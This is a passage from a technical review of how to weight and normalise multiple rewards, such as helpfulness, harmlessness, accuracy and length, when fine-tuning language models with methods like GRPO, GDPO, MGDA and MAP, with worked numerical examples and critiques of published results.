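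Their remedy is to add a strongly concave term to the reward, which favours spreading probability over several actions. In language model fine-tuning, the KL penalty already does this. Suppose the reference model gives the three responses equal probability and β is 0.1. A helpfulness weight of 0.5 then gives levels of (0.48, 0.48), a weight of 0.55 gives (0.68, 0.29) and a weight of 0.6 gives (0.83, 0.15). The levels now change smoothly but still quickly, and a smaller β makes them change faster. With β at 0.01, a developer who wants three full answers for every refusal needs a weight of 0.5055, while a weight of 0.55 gives about 22,000 per refusal. If a set of trained models contains only extremes, the developer should try finer weights or a larger β before concluding that the front has a dent.

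### Chebyshev scalarization

Chebyshev scalarization (also spelled Tchebycheff) scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall instead of a weighted sum. The developer first finds the best achievable level of each objective on its own, and these levels together form the ideal point. A policy's shortfall on an objective is how far it falls below the ideal level, multiplied by that objective's weight to give the weighted shortfall. The best policy minimizes the largest of these weighted shortfalls.

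In the three-option example the ideal point is (1, 1). The table gives the largest weighted shortfall under two sets of weights.

| Policy | Shortfalls | Weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Always (0.4, 0.4) | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Always (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Coin toss between the extremes | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
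| 70% (1, 0), 30% (0, 1) | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

If the model must always give the same response, equal weights now select the middle response, which remains the best while the weight on helpfulness is between 0.375 and 0.625. If mixtures are allowed, the coin toss again scores better than the middle response. So Chebyshev scalarization of the average levels doesn't give a company balanced individual responses. The company would have to apply the rule to each response separately to get them.

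With mixtures, Chebyshev weights give control over the trade-off. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two options scoring (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Chebyshev weights of (0.7, 0.3) produce a mixture scoring (0.7, 0.3), and other weights reach other points on the line between the two options, while linear weights jump from one end to the other. Qiu and colleagues also prove that positive Chebyshev weights cover the whole Pareto front for both deterministic and probabilistic policies. However, a solution may be only weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that another policy could beat it on some objectives while tying on the rest.

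Their algorithms work only for probabilistic policies, for which linear weights can already reach every point on the Pareto front. The algorithms alternate between improving the policy and shifting weight toward the objective with the largest shortfall. The final policy is also optimal for the linear weights the algorithms converge to, so for probabilistic policies, Chebyshev scalarization is a way to find suitable linear weights automatically.

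The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the method's use of a maximum creates kinks that slow gradient training, so that halving the error takes about four times as many steps. A smoothed version avoids the kinks and performed most robustly on strongly non-convex fronts in *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take weights as input, although the researchers had to estimate the ideal point during training.

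The extra coverage also doesn't help when the objectives hardly conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used Chebyshev weights to search over versions of the software that surrounds an AI agent. There are no intermediate versions between these designs, so the Pareto front can have dents. But on a benchmark for secure code, early rounds of the search had only two undominated designs, and by the last round a single design was best on both objectives.

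### Weights that change during training

Lu and colleagues propose two ways of adjusting the reward during training, and they present both as remedies for dents. One keeps the developer's weights and uses hypervolume, the area or volume of reward levels that a set of models dominates. After each update, it measures the model's reward levels on a validation set and computes h, the hypervolume that the model adds to that of the best models so far. It then multiplies the next step's collective reward by 0.5 + 1.5 tanh(h), which is 0.5 if the model adds nothing and approaches 2 as h grows.

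This multiplier is the same for every objective, so it changes how strongly training pushes but not the balance the developer set between objectives. It is not obvious how this would reach a point that fixed weights miss. The results are also mixed. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using three reinforcement learning algorithms and three sets of weights. Averaged over each front, the method improved all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons. In one of the others, answers grew from 677 to 813 tokens and clarity fell from 0.965 to 0.940, while accuracy rose by only 0.002.

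The other method does change the balance. It starts from equal weights and takes no preferences from the developer. At each step it computes every objective's gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises that objective fastest, and takes the dot product of each gradient with the sum of them all. It then shifts weight from objectives with low dot products to those with high ones. Suppose the gradients are (2, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 0.5) for harmlessness. They sum to (1, 0.5), so the dot products are 2 and −0.75. With a step size of 0.1, the equal weights become 0.57 and 0.43. Harmlessness loses weight because it conflicts with an objective that has a larger gradient, whereas many companies would want it to gain weight.

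With GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, the gradient-based method reached an accuracy of 0.836 with 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.980. The most accurate fixed weights in the same experiment matched that accuracy but used 831 tokens, with a clarity of 0.948. However, the training settings seem to matter as much as the weighting. The gradient-based experiment dropped the KL penalty, effectively switched off a limit on the size of updates and used a different learning-rate schedule. In the hypervolume experiment, which had more usual settings, fixed weights favouring conciseness and clarity gave almost the same result as the gradient-based method, with an accuracy of 0.837, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970.

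The weight on conciseness fell to about 0.2 during training, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. Lu and colleagues explain that conciseness is quick to learn, while accuracy needs continued effort. The final weights therefore reflect how hard each objective is to learn, regardless of how much it matters to the company. Both methods gained little on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers reduced accuracy. They help mainly when the objectives can improve together, and none of the experiments shows a dent in the Pareto front that fixed weights missed.

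### Directions that improve every objective

Another family of methods looks for an update that improves all objectives at once. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) computes one gradient per objective, finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients and moves along it. Suppose the directions of fastest improvement are (2, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. The shortest weighted average is (0.2, 0.6), with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and it improves each objective at a rate of 0.4. The equally weighted average, (0.5, 0.5), would improve helpfulness at a rate of 1 and harmlessness not at all. If the shortest average has zero length, no small step improves every objective, and the algorithm stops.

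In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) consider MGDA infeasible for large models because ten objectives and ten billion parameters require about 10¹² operations per step. A modern GPU does that many in well under a second, so the memory needed to hold a full gradient for each objective is the bigger obstacle. Their method, PAMA, avoids these gradients by working with advantages, which measure how much better a sampled response did than expected on each objective. It sets negative advantages to zero, so the weighted average closest to zero is the smallest advantage.

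When this rule is applied to each response separately, it reinforces a response only if that response scores above the model's average on every objective. That suits a company that wants balanced responses, but it can stop training too early. If the model gives the three responses from the earlier example with equal probability, its average score is 0.47 on each objective. None of the three beats both averages, so the rule reinforces none of them, even though the coin toss would score higher on both objectives.

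He and Maghsudi tested PAMA on models from GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, to LLaMA-2, with 7 billion. Each test paired a reward for longer text with one for positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness. PAMA outperformed fixed weights and an approximate version of MGDA in all three tests. It did much worse when Lu and colleagues reimplemented it for mathematics, where its accuracy was between 0.34 and 0.38 and fixed weights scored at least 0.75. The original code was not public, so differences in the reimplementation may partly explain the result. But the mathematics task also rewarded short answers, which makes it a harder test of conflicting objectives than rewarding text that is both long and positive.

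Plain MGDA can stall early, as *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) shows on a toy problem. Two losses share the same best point, but one of them is also at its minimum everywhere on a circle. When the algorithm reaches the circle, that loss has a gradient of zero, so the shortest average of the gradients puts all the weight on it and training stalls, even though the other loss could still fall a long way. The paper's variant divides each gradient by the current value of its loss before computing the weights, which favours objectives that seem far from their optimum. It reached the shared optimum in 265 steps, against 1,201 for equal fixed weights.

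The variant then applies those weights to the original gradients, so it no longer guarantees that every objective improves. If the scaled directions are (2, 0) and (−1, 1) and the losses are 3 and 1, the step is (1.8, 0.6), which makes the second objective worse.

The variant's gains on language models are small. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared the responses to strong reference answers. The variant beat equal fixed weights on every objective for both models, by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points of net win rate (wins minus losses). These four objectives conflict little, and the researchers expect larger gains for pairs that conflict more, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

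### Stopping at a trade-off nobody chose

MGDA and PAMA are proven to converge to a Pareto-stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. Stationarity rules out only small steps that improve every objective at once. Pareto optimality is a stronger condition, which requires that no objective can improve without another getting worse. He and Maghsudi describe stationary points as if they met this stronger condition. In the toy problem, every point on the circle is stationary, but nearly all of them are far from optimal.

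Even a stationary point on the true front may not be the trade-off a developer wants, because every point on a smooth front is stationary. Suppose the front is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and a method takes only steps that improve both objectives. From a starting model at (0.2, 0.6), it must end somewhere between (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6). From (0.6, 0.2), it must end between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2). A company that wants (0.5, 0.5) can't reach it from either start, although the convergence proof holds in both cases. The scaling of the gradients also affects which trade-off the method reaches. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that two versions of MGDA did best on different objectives, although no one had specified preferences for either version.

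A developer can therefore use an algorithm without weights, but it will still produce a particular trade-off. Some methods reintroduce weights. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses Chebyshev weights to explore the stationary points systematically. A developer can also state a preference by setting minimum levels, as in constraint methods such as MOPO.

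*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* keeps linear weights but adjusts the direction of each update. Its method computes one DPO loss per objective and starts from the gradient of their weighted sum. It then looks for a nearby direction that gives more improvement on the objective that would otherwise improve least. Without a cap, this correction tended to favour the objective the developer cared about less, so the method caps each objective's share of the correction at its assigned weight.

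The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as objectives. The two conflicted completely in 60 percent of the training pairs, where the better summary was also the longer one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on Qwen3-4B, the method improved both objectives, while training on the plain weighted loss generally improved the favoured one and worsened the other. The theorem shows that wherever the method converges, the gradient of the same weighted loss is zero, and plain training on that loss is also meant to reach such points. The better results must therefore come from the path training took or how far it had progressed when it stopped, so they are not evidence of a trade-off that fixed weights cannot reach.

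## Putting the rewards on comparable scales

Equal weights give two rewards equal influence only if the rewards vary by similar amounts, and they seldom do. One reward model's scores may spread over ten points while nearly all of another's fall within one point, and a rule-based check may return only 0 or 1. A developer who gives such rewards weights of (0.5, 0.5) doesn't know how much influence each one has.

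### Influence depends on spread

Each reward enters the collective reward as the product wᵢrᵢ, so multiplying a reward by a constant has the same effect as multiplying its weight by that constant. Suppose helpfulness and a second reward both run from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.5 each. Rescaling helpfulness to run from 0 to 10 changes the balance to 10 to 1, as if the weights were (0.91, 0.09). It also raises the total effective weight from 1 to 5.5, which has the same effect as dividing β by 5.5.

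A reward's influence depends more on how much it varies between responses to the same prompt than on its range. A reward that gives every response a 7 out of 10 has no influence. Suppose that, within a prompt, helpfulness has a standard deviation of 2 and harmlessness has a standard deviation of 0.5. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), a typical difference in helpfulness changes the combined reward by 1, while a typical difference in harmlessness changes it by 0.25, so helpfulness has four times the influence. Equal influence would need weights of (0.2, 0.8).

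*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the correlation between the training signal and each reward in a sum. If the two rewards above are uncorrelated, the signal has a correlation of 0.97 with helpfulness and 0.24 with harmlessness. If the rewards have a correlation of −0.6 with each other, the signal's correlation with helpfulness stays at 0.97, but its correlation with harmlessness falls to −0.40. Training then lowers harmlessness despite the equal weights, as the covariance formula predicts.

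The developer should measure a reward's spread within prompts, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the best policy. Suppose a reward scores the two responses to one prompt 0 and 1, and the two responses to another prompt 10 and 11. The standard deviation over all four scores is about 5, but within each prompt it is 0.5. Dividing by 5 instead of 0.5 would leave the reward with a tenth of the intended influence.

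### Standardising, min-max scaling and ranks

Standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range. A rank or quantile transform replaces each score with its position in the sorted order. The table applies all three methods to five invented scores, one of which is an outlier.

| Score | Standardised | Min-max | Rank |
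|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.59 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.39 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 1.96 | 1 | 1 |

Standardising and min-max scaling both preserve the relative sizes of the gaps, so the step from 3 to 14 is still eleven times the step from 2 to 3. If the developer uses the same divisor for every prompt, either method is equivalent to changing the weights. Both methods lose the original unit, so the developer should record the divisor. For example, a one-point lead on a Bradley-Terry reward means a 73 percent chance of being preferred, but this no longer holds once the reward is standardised.

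Min-max scaling depends only on the lowest and highest scores. In the table, the outlier pushes the other four scores into the bottom fifth of the scale. Using the reward's theoretical bounds avoids this but doesn't give the rewards equal influence. For example, a format check that 98 percent of responses pass has a range of 1 but a standard deviation of only 0.14.

Outliers don't distort ranks, because ranks keep only the order of the rewards, but this also discards the size of the differences between them. A dangerous response that scores −50 for harmlessness can rank only one place below a slightly careless one. No choice of weights on the original rewards can reproduce this effect, so a rank transform changes the objective.

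Sometimes a developer wants to change the objective. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) subtracts a reference value from each reward, then takes the logarithm of the sigmoid of the result before summing. Suppose one response scores 2 and −2 relative to the reference values and another scores 0 and 0. Their raw sums are equal, but the transformed sums are −2.25 and −1.39, so the second, more balanced response ranks higher. The transformed sum behaves roughly like a logical AND, favouring responses that do acceptably on every reward. Models trained on it outperformed models trained on the raw sum. The gain came mainly from the AND effect when models stayed close to the reference model, and further away the transform also reduced over-optimisation of the rewards.

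### How GRPO normalises the sum

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) rescales rewards automatically, which can hide the problem. PPO trains a second network to predict how well a response should score. GRPO does without it by sampling a group of responses to each prompt and comparing them with one another. A response's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

(its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

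With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them and then normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows that this can give different totals the same advantages. Take two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, so that each total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals differ, each total lies half the difference from the mean, and the standard deviation is the difference divided by √2. Normalising divides the first quantity by the second, which cancels the difference, so totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of (−0.71, 0.71). A response compared with one that fails both checks therefore gets the same credit whether it passes one check or two.

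In larger groups, the division preserves the relative sizes of the gaps within the group but still removes their overall size. It can also cancel a weight. If every response in a group is correct, the total varies only through the other reward, such as brevity, so the weight on brevity multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and has no effect. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes this effect for a small discount on long reasoning. The discount creates tiny differences among correct answers, and the division turns them into full-size advantages.

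That paper's remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. Totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) then give (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1), which restores the difference. But this doesn't put the rewards on the same scale. Liu and colleagues tried it on tool calling, where a model must call software functions correctly and in a set format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 29.3 percent accuracy, close to the 30.2 percent it reached with ordinary GRPO, but none of its answers had the right format.

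### Normalising each reward first

GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, computes a separate advantage for each reward, multiplies each advantage by its reward's weight and adds them. It then normalises the sum over the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. In the two-response example, the advantages are now (−1.41, 1.41) when one response passes both checks and the other passes none, and (−0.71, 0.71) when they differ on only one check.

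GDPO doesn't recover every distinction. If three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the second reward is 1 minus the first, so at equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel and every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues mention this example but state that GDPO gives the responses non-zero advantages.

Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed the per-reward step, without the batch normalisation, and their translation experiment shows why it can matter. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the readability reward dominated. In one example, the model produced a simple English sentence instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the GRPO model beat the original in 35.6 percent of comparisons, while the model trained with separate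 normalisation beat it in 68.8 percent.

The table shows part of Liu and colleagues' comparison, in percent. AIME is a mathematics competition, and "too long" is the share of answers over the length limit, which was 4,000 tokens for mathematics.

| Task and model | Measures | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | accuracy / right format | 30.2 / 76.3 | 32.8 / 80.7 |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | accuracy / right format | 39.2 / 81.6 | 40.9 / 82.2 |
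| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | accuracy / too long | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | accuracy / too long | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | accuracy / too long | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B | tests passed / too long | 63.2 / 14.2 | 65.8 / 14.3 |

When a third coding reward penalised programs that crash or fail to compile, pass rates on CodeContests tied at 65.6 percent, but GDPO reduced overlong answers from 19.3 to 15.8 percent and buggy programs from 3.9 to 2.5 percent.

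These gains are consistent but mostly modest. The tool-calling result is hard to interpret because the correctness reward's range was six times the format reward's, and there was no GRPO run with rescaled rewards for comparison. Some of the improvement may come from a reweighting that a developer could have done by hand.

Other groups have had mixed results with GDPO. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used it to train an image generator with a learned preference score and a checklist of 0/1 items. Both rewards improved, whereas training on either one alone worsened the other. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, and average accuracy fell from 25.8 percent before training to 13.4 percent under GDPO, while GRPO on the summed reward reached 39.0. Normalising each reward without GDPO's batch step reached 38.8, so per-reward normalisation alone doesn't explain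 the failure. In the same paper's tool-use experiments, GDPO beat GRPO on the summed reward in both accuracy and format with a 3B model. With a 7B model, its accuracy was slightly higher (60.1 percent against 58.4), but fewer of its answers had the right format (68.1 percent against 76.4).

### GDPO maximises a different objective

GDPO divides each reward i by σᵢ(x), its standard deviation across the responses sampled for prompt x. The effective weight on reward i is therefore wᵢ/σᵢ(x), which differs between prompts and changes as the model learns, so training does not maximise any fixed weighted sum of the rewards.

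Suppose a group has four answers: one correct but long, two wrong but short, and one both wrong and long. With equal weights, the first three each have the same total reward. GDPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.63 and each short answer 0.37, because correctness is rarer than shortness. If correctness had been more common, the short answers would have had the larger advantage.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRLa* that GRPO can't distinguish responses with the same weighted sum of rewards, while normalising each reward separately can, and they count this in favour of separate normalisation. This is a benefit only if the weights are a rough guide. If a company has chosen the weights to express how much of one reward it would give up for another, two responses with the same weighted sum are equally good, and training should treat them alike.

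Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective even with a single reward. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward maximises a monotone rescaling of the probability of success. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) derives the factor by which the division multiplies each prompt's gradient. For large groups, this factor approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. With one reward, the division mostly shifts effort between prompts. GDPO rescales each of several rewards separately, so it also shifts the trade-off between them. In large groups, raising a pass rate from 0.89 to 0.99 counts more than twice as much as raising one from 0.5 to 0.6, whereas the ordinary weighted sum counts the two gains equally.

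A company might welcome the extra weight on rare failures, but it should know that the weight is there. The division can also do harm. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that GRPO made models extremely overconfident when they predicted the probabilities of uncertain outcomes, and that removing the division restored their calibration.

Rare penalties are especially hard to put on a comparable scale. In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) used 34 rewards to train a model to transcribe document pages. Twelve of these were penalties that are zero unless something goes wrong. With the plain weighted sum, the formatting reward became the largest influence within ten steps, and the table scores got worse. Normalising each reward separately made the rare penalties as influential as the qualities they were meant to protect. The model then avoided the formatting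 penalty by not formatting text, and its formatting score collapsed.

A developer can avoid most of this by measuring each reward's spread once, on the reference model, and dividing by that value for the whole run. The collective reward is then still a weighted sum, and the formula for the optimal policy holds. Each reward's influence will drift as the spreads change, but the rate at which the collective reward trades one reward for another stays fixed.

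### When one reward is much easier than the other

Even when rewards are on comparable scales, the weights may not have the expected effect. In the mathematics runs, the models reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Liu and colleagues then tried to restore the priority of correctness on DeepSeek-R1-7B by lowering the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The first two results columns of the table give accuracy and the share of overlong answers on AIME, in percent. The original model had an accuracy of 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were overlong.

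| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Halving the weight hardly changed the share of overlong answers, which stayed below 5 percent even at a quarter of the original weight. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model will often maximise an easy reward whatever its weight. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because GRPO's accuracy rose by three points as the weight fell.

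The normalisation probably explains part of the result. Under GRPO, the length weight cancels in every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Under GDPO, a single overlong answer among 16 gets a length advantage of −3.75. With a length weight of 0.25, this becomes −0.94, about the same as the penalty for a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right.

The last two columns show the results of a remedy, a conditioned reward, which gives credit for the easy objective only when the hard one passes a threshold. Here an answer received the length reward only if it was also correct. Accuracy improved at every weight, and with GDPO it exceeded the original model's, but many more answers were overlong. The weights also had more effect, particularly under GRPO, where the share of overlong answers rose steadily from 29.2 to 51.2 percent. Under GDPO, almost all the change came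 between weights of 1 and 0.75, so even with conditioning the results did not vary smoothly with the weight.

A company could use the same method to reward helpfulness only when a response is harmless enough. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) applies a stricter gate when training a model to judge the safety of AI agents: an answer without a proper analysis loses all three of its rewards. No weighted sum of the original rewards can express this kind of priority. But if responses almost never pass the threshold, the model gets almost no training signal for the easy objective, so the threshold has to be low enough for the model to reach.

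### Weights that follow the model's progress

Several papers from 2026 adjust the weights as objectives are learned. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAW* that normalising each reward separately magnifies noise. In their example, responses differ by only 0.05 on a reward the model has already mastered. GDPO rescales this difference to 1.41, close to the 1.73 for a real difference on the other reward, and the noise reverses the order of two responses. Their stage-aware weighting multiplies each reward's contribution by that reward's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean), so a mastered reward loses influence. Developers can also multiply this factor by their own priority weights.

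Adding stage-aware weighting to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy only slightly, from 33.8 to 34.0 percent on Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 35.6 to 36.6 percent on the 3B model. The coefficient of variation also depends on where a reward's zero lies. A reward with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a coefficient of 0.2, but adding 1 to every score lowers it to 0.07. The zero of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary, so this method suits rewards with a natural minimum, such as pass-or-fail checks.

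Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. If format averages 0.95 and correctness 0.4 on scales from 0 to 1, the basic version multiplies their weights by 0.05 and 0.6, so weights that were equal end up in a ratio of 1 to 12. The method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, with one training run per setting. However, it does nothing to prevent a mastered objective from getting worse. A harmlessness reward that averages 0.95 would lose nearly all its weight, though a company may care most about closing the remaining gap of 0.05.

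DVAO, a method from Jiang and colleagues, multiplies each normalised advantage by that reward's standard deviation. This undoes GDPO's division, so responses to a prompt are again ranked by the raw weighted sum. The update differs from GRPO's only in size, and it is smaller when the rewards conflict. For example, if helpfulness has a standard deviation of 2 and the other reward 0.5, with equal weights and a correlation of −0.6, the advantages are 0.7 times GRPO's, and helpfulness still has four times the influence of the other reward. On Qwen3-4B-Base, DVAO reached 42.2 percent accuracy and kept 99.9 percent of answers within the length limit, compared with 39.0 and 96.4 percent for the plain sum. The improvement therefore comes from the size of the updates, and a developer who uses DVAO still has to put the rewards on comparable scales.

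### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train a separate policy for each reward instead of adding the rewards during training, so conflicting rewards no longer compete within one advantage. Their method, PRISM, also trains a negative policy that learns responses that fail on any of the rewards. The policies share one network, and each is selected by its own learned prefix. To produce a token, PRISM multiplies each reward policy's scores for the possible next tokens by the developer's weight for that reward, adds the results, and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's scores. The derivation extends the product formula that Shi and colleagues used to combine trained models, so in theory the result is the optimum for a weighted sum of the rewards with an added penalty for failing any objective.

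On science questions, with rewards for format and accuracy, PRISM's overall score on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B was 62.7, against 45.0 for GDPO. Much of the difference came from format. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, 81 percent of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with 26 percent of GDPO's. The reported lead of 8.0 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B contains an arithmetic error. The paper gives the average of PRISM's three GPQA scores as 58.45, but it is 47.6, which reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. On Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM led the best alternative by 0.6 points. PRISM also runs every branch for each token, so with two rewards it takes about three times the computation of a single policy.

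### Checks to run before choosing weights

1. Sample several responses per prompt from the reference model and score them all with every reward. Compute each reward's standard deviation within prompts, and the correlations between rewards.
2. Divide each reward by its standard deviation, keep the divisors fixed during training, and record them alongside the weights and β.
3. Plot the scores. Look for outliers, for rewards that nearly every response maximises, and for penalties that almost never apply.
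4. Find out whether the training software normalises the sum, each reward separately, or neither. If it normalises separately, leave rare penalties out of that step.
5. Make two short runs with clearly different weights. If a reward's level barely moves, consider conditioning it on the harder objective before trying more extreme weights.
6. Track every reward separately during training, along with its spread, because a reward that no longer varies within prompts no longer affects the model.

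## Turning a company's priorities into weights

Companies seldom state their priorities as weights. Agnihotri and colleagues ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply, and few managers could answer. Managers are more likely to want a model that is never less safe than today's and otherwise as helpful as possible. That goal specifies reward levels, with a floor for harmlessness at its current level and helpfulness as high as that floor allows. A developer can calculate the weights from the floor, the rewards, the reference model and β.

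### From a floor to weights

In the four-response example, the reference model gives A (1, 0), B (0.8, 0.7), C (0, 1) and D (0.2, 0.2) equal probability, so it averages 0.50 for helpfulness and 0.475 for harmlessness. Training on helpfulness alone, with β at 0.25, lowers harmlessness to 0.23. To keep harmlessness at 0.475, the developer adds 0.51 times the harmlessness score to the reward. Helpfulness then reaches 0.82, compared with 0.91 with training on helpfulness alone. Rescaling the weights (1, 0.51) to sum to 1 gives (0.66, 0.34) and changes β to 0.17.

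If the developer had started with β at 0.1, meeting the same floor would require a multiplier of only 0.39, or weights of (0.72, 0.28). Keeping the old multiplier would raise harmlessness to 0.58 but leave helpfulness at 0.83, when 0.86 was possible while still meeting the floor. The same instruction from managers can thus require different weights. The company should decide on the floor and recalculate the weights whenever the model, the rewards or β change.

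### How MAP finds the weights

MAP, the method of Wang and colleagues, suits a company that can name a level for every objective. The developer sets a target cᵢ for each reward, and MAP looks for the policy that meets all the targets while staying as close as possible to the reference model. That policy has the exponential form described earlier, with unnormalised weights λ. To find λ, the developer maximises

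λ·c − log Z(λ), with every λᵢ at least zero

where Z(λ) is the average of exp(λ·r) over the reference model's responses. The slope of this expression in the direction of λᵢ is cᵢ − Lᵢ, the target minus the level that the current λ would produce. Gradient ascent therefore raises the weight of each objective that is below its target and lowers the weight of each one above it. An objective that exceeds its target without any help ends with a weight of zero. The expression is concave, so it has no false peaks on which the search could get stuck.

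Wang and colleagues drew 2,000 responses from the original model, scored them once and reused the scores for every set of targets. Each search took about a second and involved no training, so a company can try dozens of targets before paying for a training run.

If the company wants levels of (0.6, 0.6) in the four-response example, the search ends at λ = (1.58, 1.81). The exponentials of λ·r for A, B, C and D are then 4.86, 12.57, 6.11 and 1.97, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.190, 0.493, 0.240 and 0.077. Helpfulness is 0.190 + 0.8 × 0.493 + 0.2 × 0.077 ≈ 0.60 and harmlessness is 0.7 × 0.493 + 0.240 + 0.2 × 0.077 ≈ 0.60, as required. In normalised form, the weights are (0.47, 0.53) and β is 0.295.

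Targets of (0.85, 0.75) can't both be met. At equal weights their weighted sum is 0.80, but the best single response, B, scores 0.75, and no mixture of responses can average more than its best member. Each target is achievable alone, so two teams that set them separately wouldn't notice the problem. In MAP, the problem shows up in the search as λ growing without converging. A more direct test is to choose some weights, find the sampled response with the highest weighted score for each prompt, and average those scores. If the targets' weighted sum is higher than this average for even one choice of weights, no reweighting of the sampled responses can meet both targets.

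Wang and colleagues offer two ways to adjust unreachable targets. One moves along the straight line from the current levels toward the targets and stops at the last reachable point, here about (0.79, 0.70). The other takes the objectives in order of priority and raises each as far as possible without lowering the rest. Starting from today's levels, this gives about (0.86, 0.475) if helpfulness comes first and (0.50, 0.81) if harmlessness does. These results differ so much that the company should choose between them, not the software. The priority search as printed only raises targets, so it has to start from reachable ones. All of these points lie on the edge of what is possible, where λ becomes infinite, so a sensible target is slightly inside that edge.

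### Setting targets, and two errors in the published method

A target of 0.6 means little when the reward's scale is arbitrary, so Wang and colleagues suggest using quantiles. With a target at the 70 percent quantile, the new model's average response should score as well as a response that scores higher than 70 percent of the current model's responses. If the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability, the developer can also set the target by adding log(1.2) to the current level, which corresponds to making the desired quality about 20 percent more likely.

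When objectives conflict, even modest targets can require a large KL divergence. Suppose two rewards are normally distributed within each prompt and have a correlation of −0.6. Raising both to their 70th percentiles takes five times as much KL divergence as raising one and letting the other fall.

After solving for λ, the company may want to know how the weights would change if it raised a target slightly. Inverting the covariance formula shows that the change in λ is the inverse of the rewards' covariance matrix times the change in the targets. Wang and colleagues' theorem mistakenly adds a minus sign. At (0.6, 0.6) in the four-response example, raising the helpfulness target by 0.01 adds 0.10 to the helpfulness weight and 0.07 to the harmlessness weight, which has to rise to keep harmlessness at 0.6. With the minus sign, both weights would fall and helpfulness would drop to 0.59. The search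 for λ doesn't use this formula, so the error affects only someone who adjusts weights by hand.

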